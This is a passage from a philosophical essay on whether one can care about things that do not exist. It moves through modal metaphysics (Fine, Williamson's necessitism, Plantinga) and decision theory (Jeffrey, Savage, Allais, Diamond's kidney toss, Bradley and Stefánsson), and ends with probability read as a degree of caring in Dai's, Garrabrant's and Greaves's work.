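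The reply is consistent, but it complicates a simple rule. Fine can say that whatever meets a condition has the property of meeting it, while Plantinga has to make an exception for things that do not exist. Masterman argues that the rule is more attractive than serious actualism, which the exception protects. He suggests weakening serious actualism instead, to the claim that, whichever world were actual, it would not be true that some particular thing had a property and did not exist. For example, we can correctly say, from our own point of view, that Socrates has the property of non-existence in a world without him. But if that world had been actual, there would have been no truths about Socrates in particular, because, Masterman assumes, a proposition about Socrates exists only if he does.

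Whichever of them is right, Fine's objection is little help to someone who wants to care about non-existent things. It concerns what would be true of an existing person in a world without him, so it adds no non-existent people to the actual world. It also relies on a property that a person has simply by being absent, and agony is not such a property. So the imagined shepherd is not in pain on Fine's view either, unless there is some further reason to think that pain does not require existence. Some philosophers also use serious actualism to argue that people who never exist cannot be better or worse off for it.

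### Williamson's alternative

Fine's objection assumes that Socrates might not have existed. Williamson denies this. He set out his view, *necessitism*, at length in 2013. It holds that, necessarily, everything that exists exists necessarily. On this view, if Socrates's parents had never met, Socrates would still have existed, but he would have been *non-concrete*. He would not have been a person or had a body or a location. Likewise, the child whom two strangers might have had exists now as something non-concrete, which is not a child but could have been one.

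One argument for this strange view begins with three claims that are each plausible but cannot all be true:

- Socrates might not have existed.
- Nothing, including a proposition, can have a property without existing.
- The proposition that Socrates does not exist exists only if he does.

If Socrates had not existed, the proposition that he does not exist would presumably have been true. Being true is a property, so if only what exists has properties, the proposition would have existed. If the proposition also depends on Socrates for its existence, then he would have existed, which is a contradiction. Plantinga denies that the proposition depends on Socrates, Fine denies that a thing must exist to have properties, and Williamson denies that Socrates might not have existed.

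Another argument comes from logic. Everything is identical with itself, so for any x, something is identical with x. If that is a truth of logic, it is necessary, which gives:

□∃y(y = x)

Here □ means "necessarily". Since x could be anything, everything necessarily exists. Someone who thinks Socrates might not have existed has to complicate the logic to block one of these steps. Williamson thinks simplicity and explanatory power should count in metaphysics as they do in the natural sciences, so he prefers the simpler logic and accepts the consequence.

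Necessitism makes serious actualism trivially true, since nothing could fail to exist. It also gives some puzzling attitudes an object. A couple's regret about a child they never conceived could be about something that exists, though that thing is not concrete and has never lived or felt anything. Necessitism helps less with Ponce de León's desire for the fountain of youth, because very many non-concrete things could have been fountains of youth and nothing seems to single out one of them as the fountain he wanted. Quine's questions about the doorway still apply here, even if each non-concrete thing is identical with itself.

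Plantinga used a different substitute for possible people, the property of being a particular person, which he thought exists whether or not that person does. "There might have been someone who is not among the people there actually are" then means that some such property belongs to nobody but could have belonged to someone. He treated possible worlds similarly, as states of affairs that exist but do not obtain, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *An Account of Abstract Possible Worlds*. His view avoids saying that Socrates would have existed no matter what, but a couple who regret not having had a child do not regret anything about a property.

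### A planet, a witch and a detective

The notional reading suits "I want a sloop" because any sloop will do. Other attitudes seem to be about one particular thing even though it does not exist. When the astronomer Le Verrier looked for the planet Vulcan, he was looking for a particular planet. Crawford discusses a man in an underground car park who is looking for the exit. Because the man must be looking for a particular exit, Crawford concludes that his search relates him to a real one. Le Verrier's search was just as specific, but there was no planet for it to relate him to.

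Russell's theory solves this better than Quine's example does. On this theory, Le Verrier wanted it to be true that exactly one planet closer to the sun was disturbing Mercury's orbit, and that he found it. "Exactly one" makes the search specific, and because it is part of what he wanted to be true, no such planet has to exist for him to have the wish. Le Verrier had earlier predicted Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and astronomers found it. His reasoning was much the same in both cases, so it is an advantage of the theory that it gives him the same kind of wish each time and locates the difference in whether the planet existed.

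The philosopher Peter Geach devised a harder case. Hob thinks that a witch has harmed Bob's horse, and Nob wonders whether she, the same witch, killed Cob's sow. The relational reading requires a witch whom both men have in mind, so it is false, because there are no witches. The notional reading is that Hob thinks some witch harmed the horse and Nob wonders whether some witch killed the sow, but this leaves out that it is the same witch. Adding the description "the witch who harmed Bob's horse" to Nob's thought doesn't solve the problem, because Nob may know nothing about the horse. "The witch Hob is thinking of" also fails, because Nob may never have heard of Hob.

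The most promising reply is that what is shared is something about the men's thoughts, perhaps their origin in one rumour, and not a witch. This explains why we would not say that the men had the same witch in mind if their thoughts came from two unconnected rumours. But the reply needs an account of how close the connection must be, and it makes Geach's sentence partly about rumours, which it does not seem to be. Meinong's followers have a related difficulty. Hob and Nob ascribe different crimes to the witch, so if non-existent objects differ whenever their properties do, something other than those crimes has to make it the same witch, and the shared rumour is the obvious candidate.

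Comparisons between fictional and real people raise another problem for the view that only what exists has properties. Someone may think that Sherlock Holmes is cleverer than any living detective. Adding "according to the stories" does not help, since today's detectives are not in them. One reply is that the comparison is a pretence. On Plantinga's account, a storyteller invites the audience to consider the story rather than asserting that it is true, and a reader might go further and imagine Holmes beside a modern detective. However, people can make the comparison seriously, as a judgement about how good modern detectives are.

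Another reply is that fictional characters do exist, as abstract objects that authors create. This works well for "Holmes is more famous than any living detective", because an abstract object can be famous. Russell would have been suspicious of this reply, since in the 1919 chapter *Descriptions* he contrasted Hamlet with Napoleon and insisted that nothing would be left of Hamlet if nobody thought about him. But someone who thinks authors create characters can accept that characters depend on people's thoughts.

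Abstract objects cannot be clever, though, so the claim that Holmes is more intelligent than any living detective needs different treatment. It can mean that Holmes's intelligence, as described in the stories, is greater than the actual intelligence of any living detective. This reading seems to capture what the speaker meant without requiring that a non-existent man be clever.

Some philosophers extend the idea of abstract characters to failed theories and false rumours. On their view, Le Verrier accidentally created an abstract object called Vulcan, and the rumour created an abstract witch whom both Hob and Nob have in mind. This explains how two people can think about the same thing, but Le Verrier wanted a physical planet, just as Ponce de León wanted a physical fountain.

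The paraphrases work well for the sloop and Vulcan and reasonably well for Holmes, but the witch remains difficult. Nearly every case also needs a different technique, though this is a serious weakness only if wanting a boat and repeating a rumour should have the same explanation.

B's sympathy, the wish that the creatures live happily for their own sake, is harder to paraphrase than B's hope. In the notional sense, B wishes that there were such creatures and that they lived happily, but someone could wish this just because they liked the idea of a busy grid. The paraphrase leaves out concern for particular individuals, which in Quine's scheme would require those individuals to exist. A serious actualist can allow that B feels just what someone worried about real strangers feels, much as Le Verrier's search for Vulcan was like his search for Neptune. But if the program is never run, there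 are no creatures for whose sake B could wish it.

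## The view that preferences rank propositions

Decision theorists mostly leave open whether there are any creatures for B to care about. In the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's 1965 theory, preferences rank propositions, so B can rank "the creatures survive" above "the creatures die out" whether or not either is true. Jeffrey also assumed that a proposition's desirability does not depend on its truth, and Joyce makes the same assumption, as Stefánsson notes in *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability*. The approach requires propositions, which Quine distrusted, but it doesn't require non-existent creatures or fountains.

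### Jeffrey's formula

Suppose a woman is thinking of going for a walk without an umbrella, and there are only two possible worlds in which she goes. In one it stays dry, and she gives that world a desirability of 10. In the other it rains, and she gives it −6. She thinks that if she goes, the chance of staying dry is 3/4. The desirability of the walk is then:

Des(walk) = 10 × 3/4 + (−6) × 1/4 = 6

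For any proposition A, the formula is:

Des(A) = Σ Des(w) × Prob(w | A)

The sum runs over the worlds w in which A is true, and Prob(w | A) is the probability of w given A. If she gives staying at home a value of 5, she prefers the walk. Like the tea drinker, she is ranking possibilities that may never happen.

Jeffrey applied the formula to every proposition she might care about, such as rain tomorrow or a friend's recovery, and on his theory an act is just a proposition she can make true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that she then assesses her own acts as if from a third person's point of view, which might be a weakness. The main condition the theory places on preferences is *averaging*. If two propositions cannot both be true, the proposition that one or the other is true must not rank above both or below both. So she cannot rank the walk above a dry walk or below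 a wet one.

Jeffrey's ranking leaves out any proposition that the agent is certain is false. Someone who remembers drinking tea is certain that she did not drink coffee, so "I drank coffee" drops out of her ranking even if she now wishes it were true. The theory is therefore better suited to things that may turn out not to exist than to things we know do not exist. B can still rank propositions about where the creatures' rule leads, because B does not know which of them are true. However, preferences about mathematical truths raise other problems.

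### Savage's acts

Savage separated what Jeffrey put together. In his theory, the agent has beliefs about states of the world and desires about consequences, and an act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example along these lines:

| Act | If it stays dry | If it rains |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the umbrella at home | A delightful walk | A walk spoiled by rain |
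| Carry the umbrella | A pleasant enough walk | A pleasant enough walk |
| The "constant act" | A walk spoiled by rain | A walk spoiled by rain |

The value of an act *f* is its expected utility, where f(s) is its consequence in state *s* and P(s) is the probability of that state:

U(f) = Σ u(f(s)) × P(s)

The probabilities here do not depend on the act, so the theory works only if the agent chooses states that her acts do not make more or less likely. A smoker deciding whether to quit cannot use "I live to eighty" as a state, because quitting makes it more likely. She has to use something like her body's tendency to react to smoking. Jeffrey's formula uses probabilities given the act, so she can describe the problem in whatever way comes naturally.

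Savage wanted to derive an agent's probabilities and utilities from her preferences alone, and his proof assumes that she has preferences over every way of assigning consequences to states. One such assignment, the constant act at the bottom of the table, gives her a walk spoiled by rain even when it stays dry, which nobody could choose to do. Requiring preferences over such acts is a well-known objection to Savage's result, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, some people, including Joyce, consider it the main problem.

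More careful descriptions make the problem worse. Savage's theory requires a consequence to have the same value in every state. If lemonade is better on hot days, the consequence has to be "lemonade in hot weather", and the agent must then rank an act that gives her lemonade in hot weather when the weather is cold. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* gives another example, in which the agent must rank an act that makes a nuclear attack depend on a coin flip.

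Savage's agent has to rank things that could not happen at all, as well as things that could happen but don't, such as a walk that nobody takes. The philosopher James Dreier has argued that this matters less than it seems to, but it is hard to see how preferences that nobody has could reveal what anyone believes or wants. Jeffrey's theory avoids the problem, but it allows the same set of preferences to fit two probability functions that differ on which of two propositions is more likely. Economists usually want to infer beliefs from choices, which may be why they have largely ignored his theory.

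### The sure-thing principle

Savage's most disputed condition on preferences is the *sure-thing principle*. If two acts have the same consequence in some state, that shared consequence should not affect which act the agent prefers. Suppose one bet gives a bottle of wine if a coin lands heads, another gives a box of chocolates on heads, and both give £10 on tails. Someone who prefers the wine bet should still prefer it if both bets give nothing on tails.

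The principle is partly a claim about things that don't happen. If the coin lands heads, you never receive the prize for tails, so that prize should not affect how good the wine is compared with the chocolates. Samuelson defended a similar condition in 1952 by pointing out that heads and tails cannot both come up, so the choice in one case should not be "contaminated" by the choice in the other. The philosopher John Broome asked how something that never happens could possibly affect the value of something that does.

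Bradley and Stefánsson (2015) argue in *Counterfactual Desirability* that how desirable an outcome is often depends on what could have happened instead. In their example, someone turns down a secure job for a more exciting one and ends up unemployed. Unemployment may be worse for her because she could have had the secure job.

### Allais's lotteries

The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known case against the sure-thing principle in 1953. In a common version, someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets at random. People choose first between lotteries L1 and L2 and then between L3 and L4.

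| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | £0 | £2,500 | £2,400 |
| L2 | £2,400 | £2,400 | £2,400 |
| L3 | £0 | £2,500 | £0 |
| L4 | £2,400 | £2,400 | £0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1 but L3 to L4. They do not want to risk getting nothing when L2 would give them £2,400 for certain. With L3 or L4 they will probably get nothing anyway, so they may as well try for the larger prize. The riskier lottery pays £9 more on average in both choices (£2,409 for L1 against £2,400 for L2, and £825 for L3 against £816 for L4).

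No utilities for these sums of money make both preferences maximise expected utility. Let u(x) be the utility of winning £x, and count each ticket once instead of multiplying by 1/100. Preferring L2 to L1 requires:

100u(2400) > u(0) + 33u(2500) + 66u(2400)

Taking 66u(2400) from both sides gives:

34u(2400) > u(0) + 33u(2500)

Preferring L3 to L4 requires:

67u(0) + 33u(2500) > 34u(2400) + 66u(0)

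Taking 66u(0) from both sides gives the reverse of the earlier result:

u(0) + 33u(2500) > 34u(2400)

The subtractions remove tickets 35 to 100, which pay the same in both lotteries of each pair. Without those tickets, L1 is the same as L3 and L2 is the same as L4, so holding both preferences violates the sure-thing principle.

Savage thought that people with these preferences were making some kind of mistake, and Jeffrey agreed. Broome's response is to say that the table leaves something out, because getting nothing is worse for someone who has turned down a certain £2,400. Suppose getting nothing in that way has a utility of −50, getting nothing in any other way has 0, £2,400 has 100 and £2,500 has 104. Then:

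EU(L1) = 0.01 × (−50) + 0.33 × 104 + 0.66 × 100 = 99.82

EU(L2) = 100

EU(L3) = 0.33 × 104 = 34.32

EU(L4) = 0.34 × 100 = 34

With these numbers, both of the common preferences maximise expected utility.

Lara Buchak proposed a different explanation in 2013. On her theory, getting nothing is equally bad in every lottery, but how much it counts against a lottery depends on what else the lottery might have paid. So what might have happened affects the choice without changing the value of any outcome. The theory fits people who dislike risk itself, but Bradley and Stefánsson doubt that it can explain a second famous case, about fairness.

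### Diamond's coin toss

Bradley and Stefánsson give a version of a case that the economist Peter Diamond described in 1967. A hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, who need it equally and have an equal right to it. Many people would rather the hospital tossed a fair coin to decide who gets it than simply gave it to either patient.

If the only outcomes are that Ann gets the kidney and that Bob gets it, the toss has an expected utility of 0.5u(Ann) + 0.5u(Bob). An average of two numbers cannot be greater than both, so the toss cannot be the best option. Buchak's theory also rules out preferring the toss, because it never values a lottery above all its prizes. Jeffrey's theory seems to rule it out too, since it ranks the toss by averaging over the two results.

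A natural reply is that Ann getting the kidney after a fair toss is a different outcome from her getting it without one. Bradley and Stefánsson accept this, but they think a good account should also explain what makes the toss fair, rather than just label one outcome "fair" and the other "unfair". They suggest that the toss is fair because the patient who lost would have won if the coin had landed the other way.

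### Adding counterfactuals to Jeffrey's theory

Jeffrey wanted his theory to cover statements like this but could not find a way. He remarked that if he had solved the problem, "you would have heard of it", and noted that this was itself a counterfactual.

Bradley and Stefánsson solve this by representing each possibility with several worlds instead of one. The first is the actual world, and each supposition adds another, the world that would have been actual if that supposition had been true. If the only supposition is that the coin lands tails, a possibility is a pair ⟨w, v⟩, where w is how things are and v is how they would be if the coin landed tails. A proposition is a set of such pairs. "Bob gets the kidney" restricts the first world in the pair, and "Ann would have got the kidney if the coin had landed tails" restricts the second.

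Let H ∧ B mean that the coin lands heads and Bob gets the kidney, and let A_T and B_T mean that Ann or Bob would have got it on tails. People who prefer the toss have this preference:

(H ∧ B, A_T) ≻ (H ∧ B, B_T)

The symbol ≻ means "is better than". Bob gets the kidney in both cases, but Ann could have had it only in the first. Suppose a result has desirability 10 if the other patient could have won and 6 if not. The toss then has desirability 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10, and giving the kidney to either patient outright has desirability 6. This is consistent with averaging, because the toss has the same desirability as each of its possible results.

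In Allais's case, getting nothing is worse if the person would have been sure of a prize had she chosen the safer lottery. The guarantee has to matter, and not just the money she would have won, because someone who chooses L3 and draws ticket 1 would also have won £2,400 by choosing L4, but only by luck. If nobody tells her the number, she knows only that she holds one of L3's 67 losing tickets, 66 of which also lose in L4.

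The new propositions combine with "and", "or" and "not", just as Jeffrey's do, so a theorem the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved in 1966 applies to them unchanged. The theorem shows what preferences must be like to fit Jeffrey's formula. Allais's and Diamond's preferences both fit the formula. With the extension, the tea drinker can also rank the possibilities for what the coffee would have been like, though her ranking still doesn't include "I drank coffee" itself. Stefánsson (2016), in *Desirability of Conditionals*, argues more generally that we cannot reduce the desirability of a counterfactual to that of propositions about what is actually the case.

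There may not always be a fact about what would have happened. Hajek, in *Contra Counterfactism*, asks whether there is a particular number of times a coin would land heads if he tossed it 1,000 times. He counts Bradley and Stefánsson among those committed to saying that there is. This doubt barely affects their treatment of the kidney, because the hospital's rule settles who would have got it if the coin had landed tails. The objection is stronger against a patient who complains that she would have won a coin toss that the hospital never held.

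Suppose the hospital announces that Bob will get the kidney on heads and Ann on tails, but uses a coin with two heads. The procedure is unfair to Ann, even though it may still be true that she would have got the kidney if the coin had somehow landed tails. The counterfactual therefore does not explain the unfairness by itself. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, explain Diamond's case by the patients' chances instead. They propose that a 50% chance of a good is worth more than half as much as the good itself, so two people with a 50% chance each are together better off than one with certainty and one with nothing. This explains why the trick coin is unfair, since it gives Ann no chance.

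### Machina's mother

The economist Mark Machina extended Diamond's case. A mother has one treat and two children. She does not mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than decide herself. One child wins the toss, and the other asks her to toss again. She refuses, because the losing child has already had a chance. If she still preferred tossing to handing the treat to a particular child, it seems that she should agree, but the same argument would apply after every later toss, and neither child would ever get the treat.

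Whether the mother is being consistent depends on the principle that a choice should depend only on what could still happen. Bradley and Stefánsson call this *consequentialism*, though the word means something else in ethics. After the toss, she can still give the treat to either child or toss again, just as she could before, so if only the future matters, she should toss again. She instead gives weight to the losing child's past chance to win.

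Decision theorists call an agent *resolute* if she keeps to her original plan even when she would now choose differently. Updateless choice has a similar structure. But the mother need not care about keeping to plans. After the toss, she has a new reason to stop, because she has now treated the children fairly.

A common argument for the sure-thing principle and similar conditions is that people who violate them end up badly off by their own standards when they make a series of choices. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) replies that the argument fails if people value prospects for their own sake as well as for what they lead to. The mother, for example, loses nothing by refusing a second toss, because it would gain her nothing that she wants.

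### Whether new descriptions make the rules empty

Broome treats the Allais case by splitting one outcome into two. If people may do this whenever they seem to break a rule of rationality, it is not clear that anyone could ever break one.

Broome made this objection himself, with an example about a man called Maurice, which Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, sets out in detail. Maurice would rather stay at home than go to Rome, rather go to Rome than go mountaineering, and rather go mountaineering than stay at home. These preferences go round in a circle, so they are not transitive. But Maurice says that staying at home is cowardly when he could have gone mountaineering, and not when he could have gone to Rome. On this description, he has four options instead of three, and he ranks them like this:

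1. Staying at home when he could have gone to Rome
2. Going to Rome
3. Going mountaineering
4. Staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering

This removes the circle, but anyone with circular preferences could do the same, so requiring transitivity would no longer rule out any preferences.

Broome suggests two ways to prevent this. We can treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Or we can let people distinguish outcomes however they like but require them to be indifferent where nothing justifies a preference. Either rule would probably let someone prefer an outcome because a fair toss decided it, since fairness is a good reason for a preference. Neither would let someone value £2,400 less because her ticket had an even number. Maurice would have to show that looking cowardly is worth avoiding, not just that he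 wants to avoid it.

This conflicts with the view, which many decision theorists take from David Hume, that no preference is irrational by itself and rationality only requires preferences to be consistent with each other. Broome concludes that Hume's followers must either accept that some preferences are irrational by themselves or stop claiming that consistency limits what people may prefer.

Dreier tries to save Hume's view by asking whether Maurice cares about the alternative he turned down. If he does, he should prefer staying at home after turning down Rome to going mountaineering. But nobody could offer him that choice, because if he stayed at home he would be turning down mountaineering. Dreier's test therefore relies on the kind of impossible option that makes Savage's theory hard to accept. Mamou adds that someone could have the same circle of preferences for a different good reason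 and fail the test. His example is a woman who gets homesick in Rome whenever she knows that she could have stayed at home.

Broome seems right to require a reason for each new distinction. But then the rules of decision theory cannot show by themselves who is irrational, because we first have to decide what is worth caring about. His approach also fits badly with Savage's theory, in which he first proposed it. That theory would need an act that yields "nothing, after turning down a certain £2,400" in every state, even states where nobody had offered a certain £2,400. Jeffrey's theory does not need such acts.

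Bradley and Stefánsson argue that their solution is less arbitrary. It treats regret and fairness the same way, and it requires preferences about counterfactuals to satisfy the same conditions as all other preferences. But those conditions do not exclude the person who minds about even-numbered tickets. Bradley and Stefánsson also say they have not explained why counterfactuals matter morally or why people care about them. Their theory represents such concerns clearly, but deciding which of them are reasonable still requires a judgement like Broome's.

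### Two ways of caring about what did not happen

A person may think an actual outcome better or worse because of what might have happened instead, as people do when they feel regret or object to unfairness. Or they may value the non-actual outcome itself. These attitudes are easy to confuse because both can lead someone to prefer that Ann would have got the kidney if the coin had landed tails, even though it landed heads and Bob got it.

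Samuelson's defence of his condition combined two separate ideas. One, which Bradley and Stefánsson call *ethical actualism*, is that only what actually happens matters. The other is *separability*, the general idea behind the sure-thing principle, that the value of what would happen in one state does not depend on what would happen in another. A person can accept separability and reject ethical actualism. Suppose the coin has landed heads, and compare someone who cares about fairness with a friend of Ann's (the numbers are only illustrations):

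| Who got the kidney | Who would have got it on tails | Value to the fair-minded person | Value to Ann's friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | Ann | 10 | 2 |
| Bob | Bob | 6 | 0 |
| Ann | Bob | 10 | 10 |
| Ann | Ann | 6 | 12 |

If Bob got the kidney on heads, both people prefer that Ann would have got it on tails. If Ann got it on heads, the fair-minded person prefers that Bob would have got it on tails, because then he would have had a chance, while the friend still prefers that Ann would have got it. The friend adds 2 for Ann's success on tails, whatever happened on heads, so her preferences satisfy separability. But they violate ethical actualism, because she adds the 2 for something that never happened.

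This pattern is evidence, but not proof, that the friend values the non-actual outcome itself. She may be pleased that the hospital was willing to save Ann, which is a fact about the actual world. To find out, we would have to ask whether she would keep her preference if everything in the actual world, including the hospital's attitudes, were the same either way.

B's hope that the creatures would survive in a program nobody runs is much more like the friend's attitude than like regret or fairness. Their survival would not change how anyone was treated or make any real loss easier to bear. The Allais and Diamond cases therefore give B little support. They show that it can be reasonable to care about a lost chance because of what it means for an actual person, even if the lost outcome has no value of its own.

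Bradley and Stefánsson's results do not show that the friend or B is irrational, either. The two prove that preferences which fit Jeffrey's formula maximise expected utility only if what would have happened makes no difference to how desirable the facts are and is probabilistically independent of the facts. (The proof assumes that if a supposition is true, the world that would be actual under it is the actual world.) Independence often fails in ordinary reasoning. If a prize is in one of two boxes, and you open one and find it empty, you know you would have won by opening the other. Bradley and Stefánsson conclude that rationality does not require people to maximise expected utility.

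A defender of expected utility theory could reply that the theory applies only where the two conditions hold, but then it would not cover Allais's and Diamond's cases as Bradley and Stefánsson understand them. The friend's preferences still fit Jeffrey's formula in its extended form. If she is certain that the coin landed heads and that Ann would have got the kidney on tails, her extra 2 counts in full.

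## The view that degrees of caring can replace existence

Ann's friend gives some weight to an outcome that she knows did not happen. Some writers think that probabilities are nothing more than weights like hers. On their view every possible world is real, and someone who calls a world improbable means only that they care little about what happens in it. B's hope for the creatures would then be the same sort of attitude as a hope for good weather tomorrow. Most of the debate about this view took place on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and decision theory, although philosophers of physics had a similar idea earlier.

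### Dai's four readings of probability

It is not obvious what the probability of a whole possible world measures. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), the computer engineer Wei Dai listed four interpretations that he had considered or held at some point.

| Which worlds are real | What a world's probability measures | Dai's worry |
|---|---|---|
| Only one | How strongly the agent believes that this world is the real one | It seems arbitrary which world gets to be real |
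| All of them | How strongly the agent believes that she is in this world | Before she observes anything she has no reason to favour one world, yet the weights cannot all be equal |
| All of them, but to different degrees | How real this world is | It seems arbitrary which worlds are more real |
| All of them | How much the agent cares about this world | It seems arbitrary which worlds she cares about, but perhaps values may be arbitrary |

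The first reading is the usual one. Dai added that most possible worlds contain no life, so if only one is real, we are very lucky to be here. The weights cannot all be equal, because there are infinitely many possible worlds and equal positive weights would add up to infinity, while probabilities must add up to 1. People who think that worlds are real to different degrees sometimes speak of "reality fluid", as if existence were a liquid that some worlds had more of.

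Dai leaned towards the caring reading because of a problem with choosing initial probabilities. An agent's probabilities before she has observed anything should express total ignorance, but any set of numbers contains some information. One popular proposal, the *universal distribution*, starts from a universal Turing machine, which is an idealised computer that can run any program. A world's probability is the chance that the machine produces that world's history when given random bits as input. Random bits are more likely to spell out a short program than a long one, so simple worlds get more weight. But there are many universal Turing machines, and a program that is short on one may be long on another, so the choice of machine favours some worlds before the agent has observed anything.

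One might answer that evolution gave us sensible starting probabilities. Dai replied that we can trust these only if evolution worked roughly like a process of updating on evidence, and that process would also have needed a starting point.

If the weights express caring, their arbitrariness is less of a problem, since people do not usually have to justify what they care about. Dai admitted that this might only turn the problem into another unsolved problem about values. He also thought that interpreting the weights as caring suited updateless choice, because an agent who cares about a world need not stop caring about it when she learns that she does not live in it.

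This argument gives someone who already thinks that all worlds are real a reason to prefer the caring reading, but it doesn't support the claim that all worlds are real.

### Garrabrant's multiverse without existence

Garrabrant, who wrote the dialogue about the cancelled simulation, holds a stronger view. He believes in a multiverse at least as large as the one the physicist Max Tegmark proposed, and he denies that any part of it exists more, or is more likely, than any other.

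Tegmark describes several levels of multiverse. If space is infinite, some regions too far away for us to see contain copies of Earth. Another level consists of the branches of quantum mechanics. The highest level contains every mathematical structure, including our universe. Reducing Suffering's *Why does physics exist* explains that this view can remove the need for something to make a mathematical abstraction concrete, because only the abstract exists. A Game of Life pattern and its rule also form a mathematical structure, so on this hypothesis the world of any creatures in the pattern is as real as ours, even if no computer ever runs it.

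The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *This review of Max Tegmark's book also occurs infinitely often*, calls the hypothesis "devoid of content". Reducing Suffering credits Jürgen Schmidhuber and Alexander Vilenkin with the more specific objection that the hypothesis doesn't say how to divide weight among the universes. Any particular division would spoil the idea's simplicity, because we could ask why that division is the right one. Garrabrant avoids this objection by saying that no division is right and that each of us supplies our own.

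His own weights favour simplicity. Late in the dialogue, A tells B that the creatures' world follows a rule that takes millions of bits to describe. B still hopes they survive, "but not nearly as much", because B thinks it more important and more beautiful when an interesting world grows out of simple beginnings. A objects that without existence B cannot say which worlds are likely. B answers that there is no need to, because someone who cares more about simple worlds already makes the same decisions as someone who thinks simple worlds are more likely.

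A then complains that B does not really *anticipate* seeing simple things. B replies that B prepares for simple things, because B's actions matter more in worlds where they occur, and asks what else anticipation could be. *Probabilities are not the right concept* (David Matolcsi, 2026) gives a similar account, in which to anticipate an event is to bet one's time on thinking about its consequences, and to be surprised is to lose such a bet. But anticipation seems to involve more than preparing, since a patient who can do nothing about an injection and has nothing to plan still expects it to hurt.

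A also asks why our world looks so simple if most worlds are complicated. A commenter quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Tegmark's Mathematical Universe* similarly argues that a random observer drawn from all possible universes would almost certainly have disorderly experiences, and doubts that any principled weighting by simplicity would change this. B responds by asking by what measure our world is unlikely. Without a measure, there can be no random observer, so nothing about our experience is surprising. This is consistent, but it also means B cannot say that we should have expected orderly experience. B concedes that the answer is "a little bit fuzzy".

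### What choices can reveal

B is right that the two ways of thinking lead to the same decisions. Suppose act X yields 10 units of utility in world 1 and nothing in world 2, while act Y yields nothing in world 1 and 50 in world 2. One person gives the worlds weights of 0.9 and 0.1:

X: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

Y: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 50 = 5

Another person gives each world a weight of 0.5 but multiplies every utility in world 1 by 1.8 and every utility in world 2 by 0.2:

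X: 0.5 × 18 + 0.5 × 0 = 9

Y: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5

The first person may think that world 1 is nine times as likely as world 2. The second may think that both are equally real but that what happens in world 1 matters nine times as much. They will agree about every choice that affects these two worlds, because only the product of weight and utility enters the sum. In general, for any weights p and q that are both positive:

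p(w) × u(w) = q(w) × [p(w)/q(w)] × u(w)

So we can replace p with q and compensate by multiplying the utilities in each world w by p(w)/q(w). In the example, these factors are 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2.

This seems to contradict Savage, who proved that preferences that meet his conditions fit only one set of probabilities. But *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (Price 2008) presents the theorem with utilities that depend only on consequences, not on the state, which caused the problem with lemonade on cold days. Economists call utilities that vary with the state *state-dependent*. If we allow them, an agent's choices no longer fix her probabilities, even if she meets all of Savage's conditions. Savage gets a unique answer by assuming that her utilities don't vary with the state, which her choices do not show.

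The problem also arises in ordinary bets. Matolcsi considers someone who would rather have one dollar if there is no hyperinflation than ten dollars if there is. She may still think hyperinflation quite likely, because ten dollars would then be worth very little. He looks for a prize that is worth the same in either case, and suggests a new happy planet appearing far away. This works for bets about rain or inflation. It works less well for bets about whether we live in a simulation, since it is unclear whether the planet would appear inside or outside the simulation. It cannot help to decide between Dai's readings, because they differ on whether a happy planet counts for as much in one world as in another.

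Matolcsi has another example, the puzzle of Sleeping Beauty. Researchers put a woman to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads they wake her once. If it lands tails they wake her twice, and a drug makes her forget the first waking. Each time she wakes, she can choose to get a piece of chocolate if the coin landed heads, or to get one if a new random number between 0 and 1 is below *p*. The *p* at which she is indifferent should be her probability for heads. If eating chocolate twice is twice as good as eating it once, then:

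1/2 = p/2 + 2p/2, so p = 1/3

If a forgotten repeat adds nothing, it matters only whether she eats any chocolate, and after tails she has two chances:

1/2 = p/2 + [1 − (1 − p)²]/2, so p ≈ 0.38

What looks like her belief about a coin therefore depends partly on how much she values having the same experience again.

These results remove one objection to B's view, that anyone who gave up the idea of existence would start to behave strangely. But they don't support it over its rivals. Someone who thinks that only one world is real can use the same arithmetic to match every choice B makes. A person might even believe some worlds are likelier and also care about some more, and her choices would show only the product of probability, caring and utility.

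The arithmetic also takes a person's preferences as given, so it does not show that someone who came to believe that all worlds are real would keep her earlier preferences. Garrabrant, commenting on a reply to his dialogue, said that his own might change. He thought that, because he dislikes risk, he might care more about complex universes if all universes exist than if a random draw had made just one of them exist.

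### Caring about quantum branches

Philosophers of physics had already met this question in the Everett, or many-worlds, interpretation of quantum mechanics. On this interpretation, every possible outcome of an experiment happens, each in its own branch of the universe. The theory gives every branch a weight, the square of a quantity called its amplitude. Under the Born rule, physicists normally treat this weight as the outcome's probability. But if every outcome is certain to happen, it is unclear what the weight could be the probability of.

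Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, proposed that a branch's weight measures caring. She imagines Alice, who is about to measure a particle's spin. Alice knows that one of her successors will see "up" and another will see "down", and that each will be related to her as people's later selves ordinarily are to them. Greaves argues that Alice therefore has nothing to be uncertain about, but still has to decide how much each successor's interests should count. Greaves holds that they should count in proportion to the weights of the successors' branches.

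In her example, someone who hates olives has to decide whether to sign a form. If she signs, her "up" successor eats olives and her "down" successor eats chocolate. If she does not sign, neither eats anything. Suppose chocolate has a utility of 1, eating nothing has 0 and olives have −1, and the "down" branch has a weight of 0.7. Signing scores 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4, so she should sign. Someone who believed in a single future with a 70% chance of chocolate would do the same.

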